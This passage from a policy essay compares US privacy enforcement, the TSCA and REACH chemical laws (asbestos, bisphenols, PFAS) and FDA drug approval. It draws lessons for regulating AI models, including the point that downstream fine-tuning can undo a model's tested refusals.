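The FTC's best-known health cases concern companies that broke their privacy promises to users. Flo, an app for tracking periods and pregnancy, promised to keep health information private but sent data about users' pregnancies to Facebook, Google and others. It stopped after a newspaper exposed the practice in 2019. Under a 2021 settlement with the FTC, the company had to get users' consent before sharing their health data again, but it paid no fine.

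In 2023, two companies agreed to pay to settle FTC cases over sharing health data with advertisers. GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, had passed information about users' medicines and health conditions to Facebook, Google and other advertising companies. It agreed to pay $1.5 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising. This was the FTC's first case under the 2009 breach rule, which gave it the power to seek a penalty. BetterHelp, an online counselling service, had promised privacy to people seeking therapy and then given their email addresses to advertising platforms. It agreed to pay $7.8 million for refunds.

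These cases changed three companies' conduct and warned others, but each came after the company had shared the data. They also relied heavily on broken promises, and did not establish that an app must meet the standards HIPAA sets for a hospital.

In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that no overarching federal law governed the sale of personal information between companies, and it recommended that Congress strengthen the law. In 2019 it counted 101 internet privacy cases that the FTC had brought in about a decade. Nearly all ended in settlements, and most led to no fine because the FTC had no power to impose one. The office recommended that Congress consider a comprehensive internet privacy law.

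The genetic testing company 23andMe held genetic data on about 15 million customers when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. HIPAA generally did not apply because the customers had bought their tests directly from the company. A 2008 federal law bars employers and health insurers from using genetic information to discriminate, but it does not cover life insurers or prohibit the sale of a genetic database.

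More than two dozen states sued, arguing that 23andMe needed each customer's explicit consent to transfer their genetic data. The bankruptcy court appointed an ombudsman to examine the privacy risks. In June 2025 it approved a sale for $305 million to a non-profit institute led by Anne Wojcicki, a founder of the company. The institute promised to follow the existing privacy policy and to let customers delete their data. No federal privacy law set the terms on which a company could sell the genetic data of 15 million people. Customers kept most of the protection they had been promised because of the company's policy, the bankruptcy process, pressure from the states and the choice of buyer.

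### The case for separate laws

A law for a single sector can be precise. The video law forbids a rental shop to disclose what customers watch, with exceptions suited to the rental business. For example, the shop may give out names and addresses if customers have had a chance to refuse and the list does not reveal what they rented. Ervin's bill would have required every organisation to use only information necessary for "a proper purpose of the organization". A shop could follow the video law by reading it, but might need a lawyer to interpret Ervin's bill.

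Specialist regulators also know their industries. An HHS investigator, for example, understands why a hospital must share records quickly in an emergency. But this knowledge seems much less useful when regulators lack the money to apply it, judging by the record on audits.

Schwartz argues mainly that states should be able to experiment and that freezing the law is dangerous. States usually act on new problems before Congress does, and other states can copy what works. In 2002 California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches. By 2009, 44 other states had followed, while Congress could not agree on a bill. State law also gave victims of identity theft free copies of their credit reports before federal law did.

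A general federal law could end such experiments if it preempted (overrode) state laws. It would also be hard to amend, because industry and privacy groups could each gather enough votes to block changes they disliked. Meanwhile, technology would undermine the law's assumptions. Schwartz compares this to American labour law, where a federal statute has barely changed for decades and prevents states from acting in its place.

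He thought the arguments for and against a general law that left stronger state laws in place were closely balanced. Such a law would help where technologies converge. In 2009, phone companies faced limits on using records of customers' calls, while Google faced no similar limits on the data it gathered through Gmail. But he expected Congress to pass a general law only if it overrode state laws, because businesses would support no other kind. Bellia, replying in the same journal, gave federal legislation and the courts more credit for developing privacy law than he did.

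Sectoral laws have also fallen out of date. The video privacy law still refers to "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials", which easily covers DVDs but fits online video less well. Congress extended HIPAA's duties to contractors in 2009, but HIPAA still has no category for consumer health apps. Sectoral laws may be easier to update than a general law, as Schwartz expected, but a general law would have applied to health apps from the start, even if its rules were out of date.

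Canada's experience suggests that a general privacy law need not end experiments with new rules, provided that legislators leave room for them. Its general law gives way to provincial laws that are "substantially similar" and requires parliament to review it every five years. In the first review, a parliamentary committee drew lessons from newer laws in Alberta and British Columbia.

Nissenbaum, Strandburg and Viljoen (2023), in *The Great Regulatory Dodge*, criticise the American patchwork of sectoral privacy laws but do not think one set of rules for every context would fix it. They illustrate the difficulty with the GDPR and California's privacy law, and propose law that has no gaps but still adapts to context. A legislature could attempt this by imposing basic duties on everyone and adding stricter ones for hospitals, banks and other sensitive settings.

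### The states' general laws

California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in 2018. By mid-2026, 24 states had enacted one, according to American Legal Blogger's *U.S. State Privacy Law Landscape Expands to 24 States* (2026). The International Association of Privacy Professionals counts 23 because it leaves out Florida's narrower law, as LexisNexis' *Consumer privacy remains focus for state legislators* explains. Nineteen laws were in effect at the start of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Indiana, Kentucky, and Rhode Island Enforce New Privacy Laws* (2025). Louisiana's and Oklahoma's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, Alabama's in May 2027 and Vermont's in January 2028.

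Most of these state laws let people see, correct and delete their data, and opt out of its sale or its use for targeted advertising. Most also require consent before a company uses sensitive data such as a diagnosis. State attorneys general usually enforce them. The laws generally exempt medical records that HIPAA already protects, so they fill gaps that Congress has left in federal privacy law. They are horizontal, but each applies only to one state's residents, and many exempt businesses that handle few people's data.

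State privacy laws still differ in their details. Alabama does not require formal risk assessments and generally does not count data transfers for analytics as sales, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026). Vermont will let people challenge automated decisions about matters as important as housing, and will require privacy notices to state whether a company uses personal data to train large language models.

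States have also started to ban some sales of personal data outright. Since 30 June 2026, New Jersey has prohibited anyone from selling sensitive data, whatever the size of the business. Virginia and Connecticut have banned the sale of precise location data. Bloomberg Government's *California No Longer Standard-Setter on Privacy* (2026) reports that Connecticut and Maryland have gone further than California in several respects, including by banning the use of personal data to set individual prices. These bans mean that people don't have to read and refuse each request.

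Some states have separate rules for data brokers. Connecticut will require them to register from January 2027, and from October 2028 they must check a central system for deletion requests at least every 45 days. New Jersey will charge registration fees of up to $1.5 million. Whether a broker may sell the diagnosis of the patient with depression depends heavily on where she lives. New Jersey prohibits the sale, but it is often legal in states without such laws.

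This record supports Schwartz's view that states experiment and learn from one another. But their most important experiment since 2018 has been the general privacy law, which suggests that many state legislators found the sectoral approach inadequate. Nobody has yet shown how much these laws reduce harm. Many are too new to evaluate, and counting statutes is a poor way to measure compliance.

### The federal bills

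Schwartz also predicted the dispute that has blocked a general federal privacy law. In 2022 a House committee approved a bill 53 to 2, but the full House never voted on it. Legis1 attributes a decade of such failures to disputes over whether federal law should override state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue.

The latest attempt is the SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans introduced in April 2026. It would let people correct their data, delete it and refuse its sale, and would require consent to use sensitive data. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it, and individuals could not sue. The bill would also override state laws related to its provisions, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

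Republicans argued at the hearing that the bill would protect people in states with no privacy law and spare businesses a confusing patchwork of state laws. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that it would end Maryland's ban on selling sensitive data and Californians' ability to make all data brokers delete their personal data with a single request. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objected that companies could still collect whatever they liked if they disclosed it in a privacy policy.

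The bill would therefore help people in some states and weaken protection in others. Schwartz suggested that when a federal law overrides state laws, Congress could let at least one state set higher standards or make the override expire after ten years. Either safeguard would let state experiments continue, but a single exception or a ten-year wait would do little for people who lost stronger protection.

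The SECURE Data Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee at the end of August 2026, according to LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. A narrower bill on children's internet safety has attracted more agreement. In June, senior committee members from both parties reached a deal on the bill, which includes provisions on privacy and data brokers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026).

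## The American and European laws on chemicals

The United States and the European Union each have one main law for industrial chemicals, whatever products the chemicals end up in. Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976, and the EU adopted its regulation on the Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals (REACH) in 2006. Each law can apply to the same solvent in a factory, a dry cleaner's and a can of paint stripper. Both leave medicines, food and pesticides largely to separate laws, such as those that require approval before a company can sell a drug.

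The two laws are about equally broad, so breadth cannot explain much of the difference in their results. They differ mainly in who must produce evidence about a chemical and in how they treated chemicals already on sale.

TSCA grew out of a 1971 report by the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body. *Synthesizing TSCA and REACH* (Applegate, 2008) describes the council's reasoning. Separate laws governed pollution of air, water and land, so a factory barred from pouring waste into a river might burn or bury it instead. These laws also ignored a person's total exposure to a chemical. A law on chemicals themselves would let the government act at the source, before anyone was exposed, and would spare companies from following three sets of rules for one substance.

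REACH rests on much the same reasoning. It replaced more than forty European directives and regulations with a single law. But its drafters could study thirty years of American experience, and Applegate reads REACH as deliberately reversing many of the choices Congress made in TSCA.

### The 62,000 chemicals already on sale

TSCA treated new and existing chemicals differently. About 62,000 substances were already in commerce when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began reviewing new ones in 1979. Companies could keep selling these existing substances without testing them, an arrangement known as grandfathering. Grandfathered substances still made up about three-quarters of the EPA's inventory in 2007, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2007), a comparison of TSCA and REACH by the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

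A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the EPA first and hand over any safety data it already had, but it did not have to produce new data. The EPA then had 90 days to object, which it could extend to 180. The Senate committee that drafted TSCA had argued that harm is cheapest to prevent before anyone makes the chemical. That argument did not apply to existing chemicals, to which people were already exposed.

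The EPA could require companies to test a chemical only by issuing a formal rule. It had to show that existing data were insufficient, and that either the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or companies made large quantities of it and exposure was likely to be substantial. The EPA therefore often needed evidence about a chemical before it could require companies to produce more. Stephenson (2006) of the Government Accountability Office told the Senate in *Chemical Regulation* that the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals. Companies also had little reason to test voluntarily, since an unfavourable result could give the EPA the evidence it lacked.

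To restrict an existing chemical, the EPA had to find that it posed an "unreasonable risk". This meant weighing the harm against the chemical's benefits, the availability of substitutes and the cost to the economy. The EPA then had to choose the "least burdensome" rule that gave adequate protection. If a company sued, the EPA had to support its rule with "substantial evidence", a stricter standard than courts usually apply to regulations.

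Grandfathering made later restrictions more expensive. Bergeson and Engler (2026) point out in *TSCA Chemical Safety* that many people took grandfathered status for approval, although it never meant that the EPA had judged a chemical safe. Over the following decades, manufacturers built processes and supply chains around these chemicals. The more firms depended on a chemical, the more a ban would cost, and TSCA required the EPA to consider that cost.

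### The asbestos ban

Asbestos is a mineral fibre that resists heat, and manufacturers used it in insulation, cement, floor tiles and brakes. Inhaling it can cause lung cancer, lung scarring, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the tissue around the lungs. Scientists broadly agreed on the danger by the 1960s. *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023) cites a low estimate of 300,000 American deaths from asbestos during the twentieth century. The EPA chose asbestos as its test case for restricting existing chemicals because the evidence was so strong.

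The EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering action on asbestos. An expert panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1986 the EPA concluded that no level of exposure was known to be safe. In 1989 it issued a rule that would end nearly all manufacture, import and sale of asbestos products in three stages by 1997. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future lives as economists discount future money. The estimated cost was between $450 million and $800 million.

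Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit annulled most of the ban. The EPA had compared banning the products to adding no further regulation, but had not calculated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace controls might save, or at what cost. The court held that the EPA had to start with the least burdensome option and show why each option was inadequate before moving to a stricter one. A ban was the most burdensome option, so it required the most proof.

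The court also found some of the costs absurd. The EPA itself estimated that banning asbestos water pipes would save about three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, and that banning asbestos roof shingles would save a third of a life on average at a cost of at least $23 million. The estimated benefits were this low partly because the EPA had counted only deaths prevented before 2000, although asbestos diseases can take decades to appear. It treated all lives saved later as an extra, unquantified benefit. The court noted that a twenty-year-old starting work would still be at risk more than thirty years after the EPA's calculations ended.

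The EPA had also declined to assess the dangers of substitutes properly. Brakes accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths it expected to prevent, and the judges considered this part of the rule the best supported. But engineers commissioned by the EPA warned that asbestos-free replacements might not be safe in older cars designed for asbestos brakes. For water pipes, one likely substitute was PVC, a plastic made from a chemical that causes cancer. The court held that once companies presented credible evidence that a substitute was harmful, the EPA had to compare its dangers with those of asbestos.

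The Fifth Circuit upheld the EPA's decision to use TSCA, a comprehensive law, for a problem that affected many industries. The EPA had argued that no other agency could deal with asbestos from manufacture to disposal. It still lost the case because it did not meet the burden of proof that TSCA imposed, and the court left in place only a ban on uses that companies had already abandoned.

### Why the ban failed

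The ruling convinced many people that TSCA could not work. The EPA neither issued a revised ban nor tried to prohibit another existing chemical before Congress amended the law in 2016. It had restricted very few even before the ruling. GAO's 1994 report *Toxic Substances Control Act* counted regulations on nine chemicals in almost 18 years, five of which GAO classed as existing. GAO's 2013 testimony *Chemical Regulation* still counted only five regulated existing chemicals or chemical classes. The five included asbestos, despite the court's decision, and PCBs, toxic industrial oils that Congress had told the EPA to phase out.

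Rothschild's study of internal EPA documents, some of them previously unreleased, complicates this account. She found that much of the delay in the decade before the ban came from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which the asbestos industry had lobbied heavily, and that the EPA had not spent the decade perfecting its analysis. The office insisted that TSCA should apply only when no other law or agency could deal with a risk, and made the EPA refer asbestos to the workplace safety regulator, OSHA.

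Rothschild also blames the EPA's own analysis. EPA officials ignored risks to the general public, left out some known diseases, and assumed that protective equipment would reduce workers' exposure, although many of the agency's experts disagreed. They then refused to put a monetary value on the lives they did count. She concludes that the EPA could have shown, with the information it had, that the ban's benefits exceeded its costs.

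Her evidence weakens the claim that weighing costs and benefits made a ban impossible. But better figures would not have answered all the court's objections. The "least burdensome" requirement would still have obliged the EPA to assess milder rules and dangerous substitutes. The EPA lost partly because of its own choices and partly because of the wording of the law.

The dispute over OSHA also shows how the reach of a horizontal law can shrink in practice. OSHA can protect a worker in a brake factory but not a driver who changes his own brakes at home. GAO found that the EPA nevertheless generally interpreted TSCA as giving preference to action under other laws. An agency that treats its general law as a last resort can leave a risk to sector regulators even if none of them can deal with all of it.

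### The 2016 amendment and its results

State laws eventually pushed Congress to act. By the 2010s, states had passed more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards. Companies often changed a product everywhere to satisfy the strictest state, since making different versions was expensive. Chemical manufacturers wanted one national standard instead, and Republicans in Congress supported them. Environmental groups and Democrats wanted a stronger EPA.

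The resulting law, named after Senator Frank Lautenberg, passed with support from both parties. It removed the "least burdensome" requirement and let the EPA order companies to test chemicals without first issuing a rule. It also required the EPA to work through the existing chemicals, with deadlines for its reviews. The EPA must now ignore costs when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, and consider them only when choosing how to control that risk.

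In the 1970s, American agencies produced very different estimates of a chemical's danger from the same studies because they made different assumptions. *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, a 1983 report by the National Academy of Sciences, recommended assessing a risk separately from deciding what to do about it. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on this history, argues that combining the two invites officials to adjust the science to suit the policy. Even when the two are separate, an assessor still has to choose assumptions, such as whether a very small dose carries a small risk or none.

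In exchange for the reforms, Democrats accepted limits on state laws. If the EPA evaluates a chemical and finds no unreasonable risk, states generally may not restrict it. Congress has failed to reach a similar bargain on privacy. Rothschild considers the chemicals bargain a mistake because an EPA under industry influence can evaluate a chemical narrowly, find it safe, and so block states from restricting it. She reports that during the first Trump administration, the EPA's evaluations excluded exposures covered by other laws.

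The EPA has made slow progress. In almost ten years, it completed risk evaluations for 15 existing chemicals and issued final rules on five, according to Bergeson and Engler. Opponents challenged all five rules in court. Lack of staff contributed to the delay. In 2023, GAO warned that the EPA would probably keep missing its deadlines unless it improved its planning for recruiting and retaining the staff it needed.

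Reviews of new chemicals now take longer as well. Before 2016 a company could start production if the EPA did not object in time, but the EPA must now reach an explicit decision on every new chemical. Bergeson and Engler report that the EPA made about 185 decisions a year between 2017 and 2024, compared with more than 700 before the amendment. The average review takes 512 days, although the law allows no more than 180. The EPA restricts about 85% of new chemicals in some way, up from 24%.

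Bergeson and Engler add that companies increasingly launch chemicals in Europe first, even though REACH requires more tests. Both work at a law firm that represents chemical companies, and the figures do not show how many of the new restrictions were justified. But the delays are real and suggest that a company may prefer a demanding list of tests to a review of unpredictable length.

The EPA issued a new asbestos ban in 2024, 45 years after its first announcement. The rule prohibits the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. Industry groups argued that it went too far, while a steelworkers' union and public health groups argued that it did too little. In November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026). The court ruled that no challenger had properly shown that the rule harmed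 it or its members, so it did not consider whether the ban was lawful.

*No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) notes that this is the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive an appeal. The ban does not cover the asbestos already in American buildings. The EPA can take little reassurance from the ruling about its other rules, because the challengers lost on a procedural point.

In September 2026 the same court did rule on the merits in another case, and annulled the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). The EPA had found in 2020 that 47 of the solvent's 53 uses posed an unreasonable risk. The court found legal errors and insufficient evidence, and also annulled the EPA's risk determination. The EPA therefore still has difficulty defending restrictions in court,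 even without the "least burdensome" requirement.

The current administration is also loosening some requirements. In July, *EPA pushes back safety requirements for 2 chemicals* (Borst, 2026) reported that the EPA was giving companies more time to install air monitoring and safety equipment. A month earlier, a watchdog had criticised the agency's new method for finishing overdue reviews as a safety shortcut (Borst, 2026, *Watchdog warns of safety shortcut in EPA chemical reviews*). The EPA has also proposed changes to how it evaluates risks under TSCA. The law is especially sensitive to who runs the EPA because the agency must make the case for each restriction.

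### How REACH works

Europe's earlier rules had a similar problem with existing chemicals. About 100,000 substances were on the European market before September 1981, and companies could go on selling them without new tests. But they had to test a new substance once they sold as little as 10 kilograms of it a year. This gave companies a reason to keep using old chemicals, even if a new one might be safer. Under a 1993 regulation, public authorities selected 141 existing substances for detailed assessment and worked through them slowly. The European Commission concluded that the process used too many resources and produced too little information.

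REACH ended the exemption for existing chemicals. Any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), unless an exemption applies. The registration describes the substance's properties, its uses and how to handle it safely. Companies must supply more data as the quantity rises, and from 10 tonnes a year they must also assess the substance's safety. Companies that register the same substance share data, which avoids repeating tests on animals.

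A company may not make or sell a substance in the EU without registering it, if the substance requires registration. The regulation's heading for this rule is "No data, no market". Companies had until 2010 to register the existing substances they made in the largest quantities and some of the most dangerous ones, until 2013 for those above 100 tonnes a year, and until 2018 for the rest.

When a company registers a substance under REACH, ECHA checks that the submission is complete but does not certify that the substance is safe. REACH registration is therefore much less demanding than the approval medicines need before sale.

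In the next step, evaluation, ECHA examines some registrations in detail and can order a company to supply missing data. National authorities investigate substances that worry them and can request further tests. Under the original TSCA, the EPA had to justify a rule before it could require such tests.

Authorisation applies to substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer or that persist in the environment and build up in living things. The EU puts some of these on a list with a date after which nobody may use them without permission. The burden of proof is on the applicant, which must show that it can adequately control the risks or, if it cannot, that the benefits to society outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative exists.

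To restrict a substance, a national authority, or ECHA at the Commission's request, prepares a case that it poses an unacceptable risk. ECHA's scientific committees examine the risk and the economic effects, and then the Commission and the member states decide. A restriction can ban a substance outright or only in certain products, and it can apply to substances companies have already registered.

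Specialists disagree about how cautious this makes REACH. Bergeson and Engler call it hazard-based, meaning that regulators can act on a chemical's dangerous properties regardless of how much people are exposed to it. Applegate finds that REACH, like TSCA, also takes risk, proportionality and cost into account. Both descriptions fit parts of the law. Much of the data required depends on the chemical's properties and how much of it a company sells, while decisions on authorisation and restriction can depend on exposure and economic benefits.

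REACH also makes more information public than TSCA does. GAO found in 2007 that REACH limited claims of commercial secrecy more tightly and did not let companies keep guidance on safe use confidential. Under TSCA, the EPA often could not share data with state officials because companies had labelled the data confidential. According to GAO, the EPA suspected that many of these claims were unnecessary but lacked the resources to challenge most of them.

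### The record of REACH

By the 2018 deadline, about 13,600 companies had submitted nearly 90,000 registrations covering more than 21,000 substances. This is far more data than the EPA ever obtained with its testing rules. The data include older studies and estimates based on similar chemicals, so the number of registrations is not the number of new tests.

In 2018, German government scientists reported that about a third of the registrations they had checked did not meet REACH's data requirements. The registrations were for substances sold in quantities of at least 1,000 tonnes a year, for which REACH requires the most information. The EU responded by raising the share of registrations that ECHA must check from 5% to 20%. A duty to produce data works only if someone checks the data and can penalise companies for omissions.

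Companies can also hide what they know. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recounts how toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont saw signs around 1961 that PFAS enlarged the livers of rats. PFAS, often called forever chemicals, are a family of thousands of very durable substances used in products such as raincoats and food packaging. DuPont suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. Laws that require firms to test their products should therefore also require them to disclose unfavourable results.

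Restrictions under REACH take years. In 2017 the Commission asked ECHA to prepare a restriction on microplastics that companies intentionally add to products such as cosmetics. ECHA submitted its proposal in January 2019, and the Commission adopted the restriction in September 2023, nearly six years after its request. This part of REACH leaves the burden of proof with public authorities and is slow for some of the same reasons as TSCA.

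The largest restriction now under consideration would cover more than 10,000 PFAS. Authorities in Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway proposed it in January 2023, with exceptions for uses that have no good substitute. People and organisations sent in over 5,600 comments, and ECHA's committees have had to examine the uses one by one. ECHA planned for the committees to finish in 2026. The Commission then has to draft a restriction and win the support of member states.

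Official reviews estimate that registration cost industry roughly €2.5 billion. ECHA estimated in 2021 that the restrictions proposed over the previous five years would cost about €0.5 billion a year and bring health benefits of at least €2.1 billion a year. ECHA's figures are forecasts rather than measurements of illness prevented, and they rely partly on the authorities' arguments for their own proposals. The benefits of registration are harder to value in money because the data protect people only if a company or regulator acts on the information.

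The Commission promised in 2020 to revise REACH and planned to propose a new text by the end of 2022. It has postponed the proposal several times. In September 2025 its internal review board rejected the draft assessment of the revision's effects. Companies still follow the four procedures of the 2006 law.

### Bisphenol A and its substitutes

Banning one chemical can lead manufacturers to adopt a similar one with similar dangers. Bisphenol A (BPA), which can interfere with hormones, is used in hard plastics and the linings of food cans, and was common in receipt paper. The EU banned it in baby bottles in 2011 and has restricted it in receipt paper since January 2020.

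After the EU restricted bisphenol A in the thermal paper used for receipts, many paper manufacturers switched to bisphenol S, which has a similar chemical structure. In January 2023 the EU added bisphenol S to its list of substances of very high concern because it can harm reproduction and interfere with hormones. Many cashiers had therefore gone from handling one suspect chemical to handling another, even though the manufacturers had obeyed the restriction.

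The judges in the asbestos case had also worried about harmful substitutes, and they required the EPA to study them before imposing a ban. Such a study can prevent one harmful chemical from replacing another, but people remain exposed to the original chemical while it is under way. Regulators can instead restrict a whole family of chemicals. When the EU banned BPA in most materials that touch food in December 2024, it also restricted other hazardous bisphenols. The PFAS proposal takes the same approach on a much larger scale. A family-wide rule is harder to evade, but it affects more products, and regulators need longer to decide which uses to exempt.

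European regulators also disagreed about BPA. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its estimate of a safe daily intake by a factor of 20,000. The European Medicines Agency, which deals with BPA in drug packaging, and Germany's risk assessment institute both disputed the method behind this figure. Each body had good reason to examine the chemical, but a manufacturer could reasonably ask which assessment was right.

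The EU is now trying to assess each substance once for all its laws. Legislation it adopted in late 2025 creates a shared database and gives the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) scientific work that other bodies used to do. Separate laws can still set different limits for toys, food packaging and medicines, because exposure and benefits differ between uses. The EU's approach combines a horizontal assessment of each chemical with sectoral decisions about its use.

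### Lessons for AI models

The two laws covered a similar range of chemicals, but American regulators required tests for fewer than 200 existing chemicals in TSCA's first three decades, while companies registered more than 21,000 substances under REACH in about eleven years. The main reasons are that REACH made companies responsible for the data and set a deadline for existing chemicals instead of exempting them. REACH also had a new specialist agency, partly funded by industry fees, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of these two rules.

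REACH gathered data quickly where companies had to supply it, but moved slowly where authorities had to make the case for a restriction. Even when companies carry the burden of proof, regulators still need officials who can judge what the companies submit. Under TSCA, the EPA's output in reviewing new chemicals fell by about three-quarters once it had to make a decision on each one.

An AI law like the original TSCA would exempt every model already on sale and make the regulator find evidence of danger before it could require a test. A law like REACH would make developers supply test results and set a deadline for existing models, much as the EU AI Act gives them a transition period. Restrictions would also have to cover a dangerous ability rather than one named model, because a developer might otherwise release a slightly different version with the same ability, much as manufacturers replaced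 bisphenol A with bisphenol S.

The analogy between chemicals and AI models has limits, because a chemical has a fixed identity, while a model can change after its developer has tested it. A toxicity test on one batch of methylene chloride is informative about every other batch, whoever makes it, so firms can share the results. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to refuse requests for help in acquiring chemical weapons. Another company could fine-tune the model in a way that overrides the refusals, and the original test results would then be a poor guide to the danger.

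New models also appear much faster than regulators have assessed chemicals. Europe allowed eleven years to register existing chemicals, and most AI models on sale at the start of such a period would be obsolete by its end. Tests for AI are less settled than tests for chemicals. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* warns that a developer's choice of test can largely determine whether a model appears fit for release. Toxicologists have argued over methods for decades, but they have standard tests for many kinds of harm. The essay adds that limits on systems that produce text and images can restrict free expression, a problem that does not arise with limits on industrial solvents.

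A dangerous AI model is sometimes easier to withdraw than a dangerous chemical. Asbestos remains in walls long after a ban, whereas a developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers. But if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can keep copies and modify them. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend requiring the original developers to reduce the risks of later modification, for example by limiting what customers can change. Many companies modify models, and they often know too little about the underlying model to test it well, so the researchers would add duties for these companies only where their changes could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

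## Approval of medicines and medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more control over its industry than the European data protection authorities or the EPA have over theirs. It must approve every new medicine, and the riskiest medical devices, before a company may sell them in the United States. The FDA is also well funded, with a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024, compared with $430 million for the FTC in 2023, according to AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024).

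### Powers gained after disasters

A 1906 law let the federal government act against mislabelled and adulterated drugs, but only once they were on sale. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a poisonous solvent and sold the mixture as an "elixir". The company had not tested it for safety, and no law required it to. More than a hundred people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not.

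Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. If the FDA did not object in time, the company could start selling the drug, much as chemical companies could with new chemicals under TSCA before 2016.

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of safety. While the application was pending, doctors in other countries discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them American. The 1938 law had been enough to keep thalidomide off the American market, but the disaster led to support for broader reform. Since 1962, companies have had to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe, and they cannot sell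 it until the FDA approves it.

These laws did not require approval for devices. In the early 1970s more than two million American women used the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that doctors placed in the womb. It caused serious infections, miscarriages and infertility, and some women died. In 1976 Congress gave the FDA power to review medical devices before sale.

### How a drug reaches patients

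A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the results to the FDA with a plan for human trials, which it may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. Phase 1 trials usually give the drug to a few dozen healthy volunteers to look for side effects and find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 trials test it on up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 trials typically compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, enough to reveal moderate benefits and less common side effects.

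The company and the FDA agree beforehand on the trial's endpoint, the result that will count as success. This may be survival, or a substitute that can be measured sooner, such as a shrinking tumour. The company submits all its data, and the FDA's scientists decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular use. They aim to finish a standard review in about ten months. Since 1992 companies have paid fees towards these reviews. The fees give the FDA more staff, but AI Now points out that they also give the industry a source of influence over the agency.

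After approval, companies must report serious side effects, and doctors and patients can report them too. The FDA also searches health records for signs of harm. It can change a drug's label, require more studies or have the drug withdrawn. Trials often miss dangers that are rare or slow to appear. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. About 20 million Americans had taken it by then.

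The FDA has the most influence before a product goes on sale. According to *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), drug companies have good reason to cooperate because they earn the most from their newest products and so will need the FDA's approval again. AI Now contrasts them with technology companies, which can treat fines as an ordinary cost of business.

### What trials found and what delay cost

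The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the FDA had allowed since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. Expert panels reviewed whether these drugs worked. By 1984 the FDA had judged 2,225 products effective and 1,051 ineffective. Nearly a third had therefore been on sale without good evidence of benefit. TSCA, by contrast, exempted chemicals already on sale.

Trials can also show that experts' expectations were wrong. In the 1980s doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats. The drugs made heartbeats more regular, and many doctors assumed they would save lives. In a trial whose first results were published in 1989, patients on the drugs were more than twice as likely to die as those on a placebo. In 2017 the FDA described 22 products that had looked promising in Phase 2 and then proved ineffective, unsafe or both in Phase 3.

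Opponents of approval emphasise the harm to patients when a good drug is delayed. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against AI licensing, cites beta blockers, which treat heart conditions. The FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure. The essay attributes thousands of deaths a year to this and related delays, citing experts it does not name. It argues that officials are too cautious because the public blames them for approving a harmful drug but rarely notices deaths from delay.

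That bias is plausible, but an estimate of lives lost because good drugs arrived late leaves out the harm avoided by keeping bad drugs off the market. The essay also cites a figure of 10 to 15 years from a drug's discovery to its registration, but the FDA's own review takes up little of this time. Carpenter and Ezell note that the main cost of approval comes from the experiments beforehand, some of which a careful company would run anyway.

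In 1988, during the AIDS crisis, more than a thousand people protested outside the FDA for faster access to experimental treatments. The FDA has since approved many drugs for serious diseases on substitute endpoints, on condition that companies study them further once they are on the market. Companies often fail to do so. For drugs approved in 2008, they had completed only 26 of 85 promised studies five years later, according to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite. Further study matters because a drug can do well on a substitute endpoint and badly on survival, as encainide and flecainide did.

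### Devices that resemble older devices

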